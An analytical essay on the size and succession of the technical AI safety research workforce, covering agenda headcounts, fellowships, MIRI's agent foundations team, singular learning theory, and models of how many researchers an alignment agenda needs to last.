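The headcount depends even more on whom it includes. An annual review of technical AI safety research includes a guess that more than 500 FTE, mostly at AI companies, were adjusting models' behaviour after initial training. The headcount leaves out most of them, and including them would nearly double it.

The figures for 2026 measure different things. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated that the people working on safety at the AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight, which suggests a few hundred. If the 2025 total has kept growing by 21 per cent a year, it is now a little over 700.

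The number of AI safety papers at conferences has grown much faster than the headcount. Three leading machine learning conferences accepted 9 in 2019. In 2026, two of the three had already accepted 999, or 8.3 per cent of their papers, based on an AI model's classification of titles and abstracts. Five of the nine early papers had links to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of the 954 from 2026 whose full text was available. Most of the growth therefore seems to come from researchers whom a list of safety organisations would miss.

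### The size of each agenda

The annual review divided the work of the year to November 2025 into about 70 agendas. According to *Methodology*, each agenda groups work with similar methods or aims, or with the same leaders and collaborators. Some agendas are closely coordinated, while others are large and have no leader. The table gives the review's guesses for six agendas. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.

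| Agenda | Aim | FTE | Papers and posts listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-theoretic agenda | A mathematical theory of agents that covers both people and AI | 3 | 6 |
| Brain-like AGI safety | Find out how the brain produces social and moral instincts | 1–5 | 6 |
| Natural abstractions | Explain how different minds come to share concepts | 1–10 | 10 |
| Asymptotic guarantees | Prove that a safety method works if it has enough resources | 5–10 | 4 |
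| Developmental interpretability | Track how a neural network's structure changes during training | 10–50 | 14 |
| Reverse engineering | Identify the parts of a trained network and what each one computes | 100–200 | 33 |

These figures are very rough because the compilers spent only about two hours on each agenda, were not specialists in most of them and used only public information. A range of 10 to 50 could describe one laboratory or a small international specialty. The compilers gave no figure for some agendas, including agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents.

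The figures also can't be added up, because one person may work on several agendas. For example, the review lists Sam Eisenstat under both agent foundations and natural abstractions. The last column doesn't show that small agendas are more productive per person, because the compilers chose which papers and posts to include.

A reader from the company AE Studio found that the entry on its work gave invented titles for three outputs, although the links were correct, and listed a critique that did not exist. The compilers had used language models for simple tasks such as formatting, and had asked ten friends and then fifty researchers to check drafts. The wrong titles do not make the headcounts wrong, but the headcounts are guesses, and readers cannot check them by following a link as they can with titles.

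Even with these errors, the agendas differ greatly in size. Reverse engineering has at least ten times as many researchers as natural abstractions. The review names only Steve Byrnes under brain-like AGI safety, so that agenda could depend almost entirely on his career.

### How newcomers learn

Many newcomers enter through a fellowship, in which an experienced researcher supervises a short project. MATS is one of the best-known programmes. According to the Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's *MATS Summer 2026 Fellowship*, it offered 12 weeks in Berkeley or London in summer 2026, with a $15,000 stipend and possible extensions of 6 to 12 months. SPAR listed 137 mentored projects for spring 2026, in subjects from AI control to the screening of synthetic DNA orders. The AI company Anthropic has run a fellowship since early 2025. More than 200 people have joined it, and over 65 per cent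 of them have published work from it.

Other programmes supply small agendas with people already trained in another subject. PrincInt, formerly PIBBSS, pairs researchers from fields such as neuroscience and economics with AI safety mentors for three months, and pays the researchers $4,000 a month plus housing support. Iliad, an organisation for mathematical alignment research, runs a month-long course in London for mathematicians and physicists, who can then apply for its three-month fellowship.

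The university groups in the 2025 headcount had between 3 and 15 members, about the size of ordinary biology laboratories. Doctoral study takes much longer than a fellowship. A doctoral student may work with the same supervisor for five years, whereas a fellow may get little individual teaching. MATS's mentor profile *Abram Demski* describes a project in agent foundations, and MATS elsewhere lists Demski's mentoring time as one to two hours of individual meetings a week, or 12 to 24 hours over 12 weeks.

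Many fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants, yet some still leave places empty. By one estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete a fellowship in 2026, which is three or four for every technical researcher counted in 2025.

Few programmes publish what happens to their graduates. MATS reports that about 80 per cent of those who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, and 10 per cent founded an AI safety organisation. The same share probably does not apply to every fellowship. If 80 per cent of this year's fellows found jobs in the field, they would add at least 1,600 people, but a headcount of 600 growing at 21 per cent a year adds only about 126. Some people complete more than one fellowship, and others go into policy or join organisations not included in the headcount, but these explanations would have to account for a gap of more than 1,400 people.

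The share of newcomers who stay in AI safety is too broad a measure of whether an agenda is gaining successors. Someone who learns agent foundations and then tests commercial chatbots is still in the field, but has not become a successor in agent foundations. The published outcomes do not show how many successors any agenda has gained.

There are fewer experienced mentors than applicants. Organisations with few senior researchers look for recruits who can work without much supervision, so new graduates of short programmes struggle to get the longer apprenticeship they need. Recent advances in AI may also be reducing demand for junior staff.

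In spring 2026, the alignment theory organisation AFFINE tried to get around the shortage by having participants teach one another. Thirty people attended a month-long seminar at Hostačov, near Prague, with nineteen mentors, some of whom came for only part of it. An app let participants list topics they could explain. AFFINE reports that participants learned mostly from one another, and that a month later they were still in contact with an average of seven people from the seminar.

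The seminar concentrated on choosing and framing problems because AFFINE expects AI to become much better at solving well-defined ones. That may be a sensible division of labour, but slow feedback makes it hard to teach people how to frame problems. Participants rated the seminar's effect on their understanding of alignment at 8.6 out of 10. This suggests that they valued the seminar, but it doesn't measure whether they became better at choosing problems.

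### Agent foundations after MIRI

Researchers in agent foundations ask how an idealised agent should make decisions, reason about itself and trust other agents. For example, they ask under what conditions an AI that can rewrite its own program would keep the properties that made it safe, even though it cannot predict everything its improved version will do.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, was for years the main employer of people working on such questions. According to its 2024 strategy update, MIRI made agent foundations its main focus in 2013 but shifted to more engineering-heavy research between 2017 and 2020. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that public communication and policy had become the top priority, though some technical research would continue. MIRI's leaders had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time,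 and saw more promise in international agreements to halt the development of the most advanced AI.

In June, MIRI (2024) announced that its Agent Foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month to work independently. MIRI's senior staff had considered changing the team's focus, or keeping it legally part of MIRI with separate funding, but decided against both. A reader of MIRI's newsletter objected that a pause in AI development would help only if somebody used the extra time for research.

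In the 2025 headcount, organisations listed under agent foundations had 18 FTE, ten of them at MIRI. When the compiler marked MIRI's research as closed, eight FTE remained, in three small groups. Counted staff therefore fell by more than half in one year, but the actual loss was smaller because the count leaves out researchers who carry on without an employer.

Abram Demski, one of those who left, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (August 2024) that the decision process at MIRI, and later grant and job applications, had taken up much of the research time in the first half of the year. After a little over a month without a job, Demski had no grant and had opened a page for monthly donations. Demski planned to keep doing much the same research, as people inside and outside MIRI had advised.

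Training resumed within a year. According to Demski's *Understanding Trust Project Update* (January 2026), four people joined a mentored project in spring 2025, and two of them, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, became co-authors of a paper. Demski also got funding for 2025 and 2026, and agreed to mentor at MATS in summer 2026. The MATS profile now lists Demski as a research scientist at AFFINE.

Rapoport's progress is the clearest sign of a possible successor. In early 2026, a year after Rapoport started as Demski's mentee, AFFINE listed Rapoport among the mentors it announced for its seminar. The list of mentors published after the event does not include Rapoport, so the announcement may show only that AFFINE considered a recent mentee ready to teach. Becoming a mentor also does not guarantee a lasting job in the agenda.

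Leaving MIRI may have made it easier for Demski to pass on some of the knowledge. Demski wrote that MIRI's secrecy had deprived researchers of feedback and probably slowed their work, and wanted to be more open from then on. The weekly meetings of the 2025 project have continued, and anyone interested can ask to join. Demski recorded most of them to explain the research, but editing the recordings takes time away from research and Demski disliked doing it, so only two were online by January 2026.

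In 2026 the research group Dovetail offered ten-week fellowships to people in the UK, for a team of two leaders and roughly four to six others. It warned applicants that they would need about six weeks to learn how the concepts relate to the research problems, leaving four weeks for research, and that major results usually take more than ten weeks. It did not ask for prior knowledge of the subject, since "no one is an expert in agent foundations". Vanessa Kosoy, who leads the learning-theoretic agenda, offered to mentor a PIBBSS fellow in the summer of 2026, with the possibility of a paid research post afterwards. The agenda has only about three researchers, so one permanent recruit would enlarge it by about a third.

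The community still meets. *Agent Foundations 2025 at CMU* was an invitation to 30 to 40 people to meet at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and Iliad's *Announcing Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* announced the third conference in the series, planned for about 35. These numbers show that the community still has enough interested people for a five-day meeting, but not that it has stayed the same size, because the organisers choose how many people to invite.

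The evidence on the agenda's output is also mixed. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, which traces research directions through 323 events, records few in agent foundations after 2021 and only one in 2024, MIRI's change of strategy. However, preprints continued to appear, and the event count partly reflects how thoroughly the author searched each period. Agent foundations made up only 27 of the 2,328 safety papers accepted at the three machine learning conferences from 2019 to 2026, but this share understates the agenda's output because much of its work appears on blogs or at specialist meetings.

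Agent foundations therefore lasted at least two years after losing its main employer. Demski's case may make the recovery look easier than it was, because a researcher who found no funding and left the field would have had less reason to publish updates. The agenda also lost its largest group of researchers working together on steady salaries, and grants that last a year or two are a poor basis for taking on students.

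### Singular learning theory and Timaeus

Developmental interpretability grew from a few people who applied singular learning theory to neural networks. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe had developed the theory and set it out in a 2009 book. The founders of the research organisation Timaeus, including Jesse Hoogland and the mathematician Daniel Murfet, began using it for alignment in 2023.

Different settings of a neural network's parameters can produce the same behavior, which standard statistical theory assumes cannot happen. For example, if a network multiplies its input by one parameter, a, and then by another, b, only the product ab affects the result, so the settings (2, 3) and (1, 6) behave identically. Watanabe showed how to measure the complexity of a solution with a number called the learning coefficient, λ. A solution with a small λ is simple in the sense that many nearby settings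 work almost as well.

For n data points, Bayesian learning favours the solution with the lowest value of approximately

nL + λ ln n,

where L is the solution's average error. Suppose one solution has an error of 0.10 and a λ of 5, and another has an error of 0.09 and a λ of 10. The simpler one is favoured until there are about 4,200 data points. After that, the benefit of the smaller error outweighs the cost of complexity, so learning should switch to the more accurate solution. Researchers in developmental interpretability look for comparable changes in real networks during training, and ask whether a new ability or an unwanted tendency appears at the same time.

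Timaeus had eight FTE in the 2025 headcount, two years after its founding. The annual review estimated that the whole agenda had 10 to 50 FTE and listed 14 papers and posts. Timaeus could therefore employ between 16 and 80 per cent of the people in its agenda. At 80 per cent, its closure would be as large a common shock as the departure of MIRI's team was for agent foundations. The review lists only private funders for the agenda, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

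Newcomers to singular learning theory have several advantages over newcomers to agent foundations. They can learn a developed body of mathematics from a book and test ideas on small networks, so they find out fairly quickly when they are wrong. They also have more places to work, because the subject overlaps with mainstream statistics and machine learning. Both agendas still require unusual mathematical skill. Singular learning theory uses algebraic geometry, which few machine learning researchers have studied, and for agent foundations Demski looks for people who combine mathematics with philosophy.

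It is not possible to tell from this comparison which of these differences mattered most. Developmental interpretability also started when funders and researchers had become much more interested in examining real neural networks, whereas MIRI's leaders had come to doubt that agent foundations would produce results in time. A theory with equally good textbooks might have failed to attract anyone ten years earlier. Similar attempts may also have failed without leaving any record.

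### Jobs in theory in 2026

Newcomers in both specialties have more sources of support in 2026 than MIRI's researchers had when they left MIRI. Iliad first held its main conference in 2024 and expected more than 100 people at the 2026 one. The conference covered both singular learning theory and agent foundations. PrincInt and the Fields Institute, a mathematics centre in Toronto, advertised two-year postdoctoral posts in the mathematics of AI interpretability. The research topics include the geometry of learning, which is close to singular learning theory. Dellago's page on the forum LessWrong lists two new theory groups, AIXI Labs and Principia. Principia, led by Andrew Saxe, planned to hire two or three fellows for six months.

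*A Genealogy of AI Safety* reports that government funding for AI safety overtook philanthropy around 2023. ARIA, a British public research agency, pays for Dovetail's fellowships, and the annual review lists it among the funders of the learning-theoretic agenda. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, the agency also joined Google DeepMind and the charity Schmidt Sciences in a $10 million funding call on the safety of groups of AI agents. Some of that money may pay for theory, but the call covers multi-agent safety in general.

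Private donors can still have a large effect because short theory programmes are cheap. In *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment*, AFFINE asked for at least $179,520 to run its seminar, or about $6,000 for each of the thirty people who eventually took part. With more money, it hoped to support about ten of the most promising participants for up to a year, and it was still planning such a fellowship after the seminar.

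Most of these jobs end before a newcomer could expect to train anyone else. A mathematician with a doctorate who spent ten weeks with Dovetail, six months at Principia and two years in Toronto would have worked for about two years and eight months in three temporary jobs. They would still need a longer post to become a mentor, and so would any students they took on.

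## Estimating how many researchers an alignment agenda needs

No study has measured how many researchers an alignment agenda needs to last. Most agendas are only a few years old, and nobody has followed enough of them to see which sizes survive. Any estimate therefore depends on assumptions about how often researchers leave, how many newcomers they train and how many of those newcomers stay. On plausible assumptions, a theoretical agenda needs roughly 8 to 15 active researchers for a good chance of lasting twenty years, and an experimental one needs 20 to 37. These figures hold only if no single organization's closure would remove all the researchers. If an agenda has only one employer, adding a second could reduce the risk more than doubling the staff would.

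The number also depends on the aim. The aim might only be to have someone who can still explain the agenda's work in ten years, so that others could take it up again. It might be to replace the people who leave, or to replace them and still make progress on the agenda's problems.

### The annual balance

Suppose an agenda has ten researchers and 15 per cent of them leave each year. It needs 1.5 recruits a year to stay the same size. Three of the ten are mentors, each mentor takes two trainees a year, and 20 per cent of the trainees stay in the agenda. That supplies 3 × 2 × 0.2 = 1.2 recruits a year, so the agenda shrinks. Its replacement number is 1.2/1.5, or 0.8.

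If the agenda always has three mentors, it settles at eight people, because at that size as many people join as leave, 1.2 a year. If the number of mentors falls in proportion to the headcount, the agenda shrinks by 3 per cent a year and has about five people left after twenty years.

Any one of three small changes would close the gap. A fourth mentor would raise the supply to 1.6 recruits a year, and persuading 25 per cent of trainees to stay would raise it to 1.5. Cutting departures to 12 per cent would lower the number needed to 1.2. Hiring five researchers who do not mentor would widen the gap, since a group of fifteen would lose 2.25 people a year and the three mentors would still supply only 1.2.

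In general, an agenda keeps its size if

m × t × s ≥ d,

where m is the share of researchers who mentor, t is the number of trainees per mentor per year, s is the share of trainees who stay and d is the share of researchers who leave each year. Headcount does not appear in this condition, so the balance alone gives no minimum size.

The best data on departures cover science as a whole. Kwiek and Szymula (2024), in *Quantifying attrition in science*, tracked 142,776 scientists in 38 countries who first published in 2000. About a third had stopped publishing after five years and half after ten, equivalent to a steady loss of 7 or 8 per cent a year. Scientists who started in 2010 left faster, at about 9 per cent a year.

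Those scientists stopped publishing altogether, but people can also leave an agenda without leaving research. Taylor's *Scientists Don't Stay for Long in Their Jobs Anymore* reports a study in which half of the scientists who entered a discipline had left it within five years, or about 13 per cent a year. In the 1960s it took 35 years for half to leave, or 2 per cent a year. An alignment agenda is narrower than a discipline and many of its jobs last only a year or two, so a reasonable range is 10 to 20 per cent a year, with 15 per cent as the middle figure.

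Two trainees per mentor may be slightly high. *Where do MATS alumni go?* puts a typical MATS cohort at about 120 fellows and 100 mentors. To reach two trainees a year, a mentor would have to join more than one cohort or also supervise people elsewhere.

The share of trainees who stay in their mentor's agenda is the weakest input. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* counts 446 fellows over four years, and 80 per cent of alumni work in AI safety or security. If a quarter of those alumni remain in their mentor's agenda, 20 per cent of all trainees stay, but nobody has published the actual figure for how many remain. In an earlier survey, *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 49 per cent of respondents were working or interning in alignment or control and 29 per cent were doing alignment research independently. An internship or independent research may not lead to a lasting post. If only 10 per cent of trainees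 stay, the ten-person agenda gains 0.6 recruits a year, well under half of what it needs.

### If nobody new arrives

If 15 per cent of researchers leave each year, the chance that a given researcher is still active after ten years is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20 per cent. If researchers decide independently whether to leave, the chance that all N have left by then is (1 − 0.85¹⁰)ᴺ. The table repeats the calculation for other departure rates.

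| Share leaving each year | All of 3 gone after ten years | All of 10 gone | All of 20 gone | Researchers needed for a 95% chance that one remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0.14 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | 5 |
| 10% | 0.28 | 0.01 | under 0.01 | 7 |
| 15% | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 14 |
| 20% | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 27 |

Raising the departure rate from 10 to 20 per cent almost quadruples the number of people needed. Kwiek and Szymula found that departures were most common in the first six to eight years of a career, so a group of ten established researchers should outlast a group of ten newcomers.

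If the aim is only to have someone who can explain the work, former researchers also count. Suppose half of those who leave could still explain it well after ten years and would be willing to. Then four people, instead of fourteen, are enough for a 95 per cent chance of having at least one who can.

Recruits make more difference the longer the agenda has to last. Suppose the agenda replaces its people exactly on average, but departures and arrivals happen at random. The chance that it dies out within y years is

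(ry/(1 + ry))ᴺ,

where r is the rate of departure, 0.163 per person per year if 15 per cent leave each year. For a 95 per cent chance of lasting ten years, the agenda needs 7 researchers with recruits and 14 without. For twenty years, it needs 12 with recruits and 76 without. The formula treats every recruit as able to train others at once, so 12 is probably a little low.

### When an employer closes

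All these calculations assume that people leave one at a time. Suppose instead that everyone working on an agenda depends on one funder or employer, which has a 5 per cent chance of withdrawing each year. The chance that it withdraws within ten years is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent, regardless of how many researchers the agenda has.

The only evidence on the true closure rate is a single case. MIRI parted with its agent foundations team eleven years after making the subject its main focus. One closure in eleven years would be a rate of about 9 per cent a year, but a single team could easily have closed unusually early by chance.

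The next table combines employer closures with ordinary departures. It assumes that no one joins, 15 per cent of researchers leave each year, each employer independently has a 5 per cent chance of closing each year, and everyone at a closed employer leaves the agenda.

| Researchers | Independent employers | Chance that nobody remains after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.41 |
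| 10 | 2 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 4 | 0.13 |

An agenda is safer with ten people at two independent employers than with twenty at one. Two institutes that depend on grants from the same foundation would probably close at the same time, so an agenda with four small groups and one donor may belong in the first row.

Researchers may continue working on an agenda after their employer closes. If half of them carry on elsewhere, the risk for ten researchers at one employer falls from 0.47 to 0.21, and for twenty it falls from 0.41 to 0.06. Headcount then matters again, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who continues. Demski, for example, continued after leaving MIRI. A commenter on *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* said another agenda was alive in other parts of the community after its flagship team had closed, but invited others to disagree.

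Spreading people out may do little harm to established researchers, as the German dismissals suggest, but a trainee whose only mentor is busy needs someone else nearby to ask.

### A theoretical and an experimental agenda

Experimental agendas probably need more people than theoretical ones because they depend on more kinds of skill. A simple way to model this is to assume that a theoretical agenda needs one kind of expertise and an experimental agenda needs two, held by different people. For example, some researchers might build the software for examining a neural network while others design the experiments and interpret the results. The experimental agenda then fails if it loses everyone with either kind of expertise.

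To make progress, an agenda needs enough research time as well as enough people to survive. Suppose it works on three to five problems at once, with a theoretical problem occupying two or three full-time equivalents and an experimental one four to six. Suppose also that mentors spend a fifth of their time on trainees, and that everyone spends a fifth on grant applications, administration and writing up results. If just enough people mentor to keep the agenda's size steady, about 73 per cent of its working time is left for research.

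The table gives the resulting ranges. The first two rows use annual departure rates of 10 to 20 per cent and require a 95 per cent chance of success. The low figures in the first row also count half the former researchers as able to explain the work. None of the rows accounts for employers closing, so each agenda would also need several independent employers.

| Aim | Theoretical agenda | Experimental agenda |
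|---|---|---|
| Someone can explain the work in ten years, without recruits | 3–27 | 7–65 |
| The agenda replaces its people and lasts twenty years | 8–15 | 20–37 |
| It also makes progress on three to five problems | 9–21 | 20–42 |

The first row has the highest upper figures because no one is recruited in that case. An agenda can have fewer researchers if new ones are trained to succeed them, but this requires mentors and jobs for the trainees.

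These ranges depend on the assumptions, and the true number could lie outside them. For example, a theoretical agenda with 15 per cent departures needs 6 researchers instead of 12 if an 80 per cent chance of lasting twenty years is acceptable.

The progress row is the most speculative, because extra people speed up research only if the problem can be divided. Some alignment researchers argue that capable newcomers tend to start their own research directions, so four times as many people would not finish an agenda in a quarter of the time. These newcomers may help the field without adding anyone to the original agenda.

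By these estimates, the learning-theoretic agenda, with about three researchers, is too small to rely on its own trainees for twenty years. Reverse engineering, with 100 to 200, is far above every figure in the table. Developmental interpretability has between 10 and 50, so it could be too small or large enough.

### Whether a small agenda should be kept alive

An agenda below these numbers can survive if outsiders join. The ten-person agenda loses 1.5 people a year and trains 1.2, so one outsider about every three years would make up the difference. Agent foundations seems fairly open to outsiders, since Dovetail expects its fellows to start research after about six weeks. But outsiders have to know the agenda exists, and somebody has to pay them.

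Good records also reduce the number of researchers an agenda needs. If a capable outsider had an even chance of reconstructing a three-person agenda from its papers and recordings, the risk of losing the work would fall from 0.52 to 0.26. Doubling the headcount to six would reduce the risk by about as much. Writing a clear account of the main results, the failed attempts and the reasons for abandoning them might take one person-year, while employing three more people for ten years would take 30.

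Some agendas may deserve to end. In the discussion of *PSA almost nobody is working on alignment*, one commenter argued that theoretical alignment was in a slump because companies had built capable AI by trial and error. Theorists had expected that building AI would require a deeper understanding of intelligence, and that this understanding would also show how to steer it. Another commenter replied that the difficulty of theory was not a reason to do empirical work if empirical methods would fail on superhuman systems. A third favoured more investment in foundations but thought that dismissing the incremental work most people do would be a huge mistake.

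The same commenters disagreed about whether theory usually comes first in science. Einstein published the equations of general relativity in 1915, and a detector first picked up the gravitational waves they predicted a century later. The physicists who built the first nuclear reactors had to measure how uranium behaved because they could not calculate it from theory. Neither example shows whether theory or experiment should come first in alignment. The case for ending an agenda is stronger when its own researchers conclude that a central assumption was wrong than when another approach becomes more popular.

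Sustaining an agenda also takes people from other work. To gain 1.5 recruits a year when 20 per cent of trainees stay, ten researchers have to train 7.5 people a year. If 80 per cent of all trainees remain in AI safety, 4.5 of them go on to other safety work each year, and much of the training effort therefore benefits other agendas. The ten researchers are less than 2 per cent of the roughly 600 counted in 2025.

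Whether researchers on a small agenda would do more good elsewhere depends on what their agenda adds. Kidd (2023), in *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, suggested pursuing agendas that would fail for different reasons. Suppose two agendas each have a 10 per cent chance of producing a method that works. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 19 per cent. If both rest on the same assumption and would succeed or fail together, it is still 10 per cent. There is therefore less reason to protect a small agenda if it shares its main assumption with a large one.

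### Learning beside an AI system

AI could change every term in the annual balance. If a system answers routine questions, each mentor might take three trainees a year instead of two, which would raise the ten-person agenda's supply from 1.2 recruits to 1.8. But if AI also does the work junior staff used to do, there may be fewer posts for trainees. If the share who stay fell from 20 to 10 per cent, the agenda's supply would be only 0.9 recruits a year, even with three trainees per mentor.

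Junior scientists also learn from their work. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that they pick up tacit knowledge and judgement by reading papers, writing code, preparing samples and inspecting data. *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work* (2026) likewise describes doctoral tasks as having a dual function. A student who hands the analysis to an AI system may get the same result sooner but learn less.

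Experiments on short tasks suggest that this loss is real. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library and randomly gave some of them an AI assistant. According to Anthropic, those with the assistant were not significantly faster, and they scored 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those who wrote the code by hand. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, which is worrying because people who use AI for research need to notice when it is wrong.

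In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with help available on request, then alone again. When help cost less, they asked for it more often, and those who asked did worse once help was removed. This is weaker evidence than random assignment would give, because people who asked for help may have been struggling anyway.

The effect also depends on who uses AI and how. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those who had qualified for elite contests. Among people who began in the AI era and reached the main university contest, those whose signs of AI use increased more did better in tests without AI. Selection probably explains this, since contests that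 forbid AI admit people who used it to practise more and exclude those who used it to avoid practising. An alignment fellowship could select applicants in a similar way by asking them to explain a proof or find a flaw in an experiment without help.

None of these studies followed anyone through several years of research training. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that records of AI use at work show how people apply skills they already have, but reveal much less about whether newcomers are learning any. It does not conclude that AI is eroding learning on a large scale.

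Whom newcomers learn from may matter as much as what work they do. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which each novice works for one expert and becomes as skilled as that expert. Novices cannot pay the best experts to take them on, so they offer their labour instead, which automation makes less valuable. Suppose an expert with a skill of 10 needs four novices, but only two after automation. If the other two go to an expert with a skill of 6, all four still have jobs, but they reach an average skill of 8 instead of 10.

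Automation can also have the opposite effect. If it saves the better expert enough time to run two projects, all four novices can stay, and three projects would make room for six. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI looks more like displacement, but there is little direct evidence on which experts novices move to. Fellowships may reduce displacement in alignment because they pay trainees from grants, but a mentor who gets more help from an AI system than from a fellow may still stop volunteering.

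The hopeful view is that AI frees students for the harder parts of research. *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (2026) proposes that physics doctoral students spend less time writing code and more time developing intuition, choosing questions and judging whether results are trustworthy. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) has the same goal but acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to teach this understanding without the years of hands-on work that used to build it. It recommends deliberately setting aside resources for training, because a group that looks only at productivity will cut it.

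For a theoretical agenda, proof-checking software can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but someone still has to judge whether the theorem captures what people want from a safe AI system. An AI system might help with that judgment, but relying on it entirely would mean trusting an AI to judge the methods for making AI trustworthy. The number of people an agenda needs may therefore fall sharply without reaching zero.

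### Two years or twenty

How far ahead to plan depends on how fast AI advances. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

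Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers must work to double AI progress through better methods alone. Because progress also comes from extra computing power, they must find better methods two to three times as fast. Finding them takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, researchers must work four to nine times as fast, and perhaps ten times now that the easier ideas are gone. Cotra compares this to giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes for everyone else, and doubts that any amount of hiring could have given Anthropic the same speedup.

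With that much help, three alignment researchers could do more than thirty could without it, since three people have far less to coordinate. Progress would then require far fewer researchers, but the risk that all three leave would not change. The gain may be smaller in alignment theory, because much of the evidence for the acceleration comes from tasks with clear answers.

Forecasts based on these figures differ widely. Cotra's simplest extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites Benjamin Todd's projection that AI research at Anthropic will plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of 2027. Mowshowitz also reports that METR puts the acceleration at 1.3 to 3 times, and accepts that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. According to Lorica, including models from other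 companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot easily narrow the range.

If only the next two years matter, the priority should be keeping an agenda's current researchers. If 15 per cent of researchers leave each year, the chance that all three members of an agenda leave within two years is 2 per cent, while the chance that their only employer closes is 10 per cent. A grant that researchers can take to a new employer would therefore be more useful than a doctoral programme, whose first graduates would arrive too late. Over twenty years, the chance of a closure rises to 64 per cent, and almost any small agenda dies out without recruits.

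A single mentor faces the same choice. Suppose training two people takes a fifth of a mentor's year, 20 per cent of trainees stay, and a recruit needs another year before doing useful research. After two years, the mentor has given up 0.2 years of research time and the agenda has gained nothing. After twenty years, the agenda has gained about 2.1 years of research. If a later year of research is worth as much as one now, training is worthwhile when the work has at least a 9 per cent chance of still mattering after the first two years. If a year now is worth five later ones, because decisions about powerful AI are close, the chance must be at least 47 per cent.
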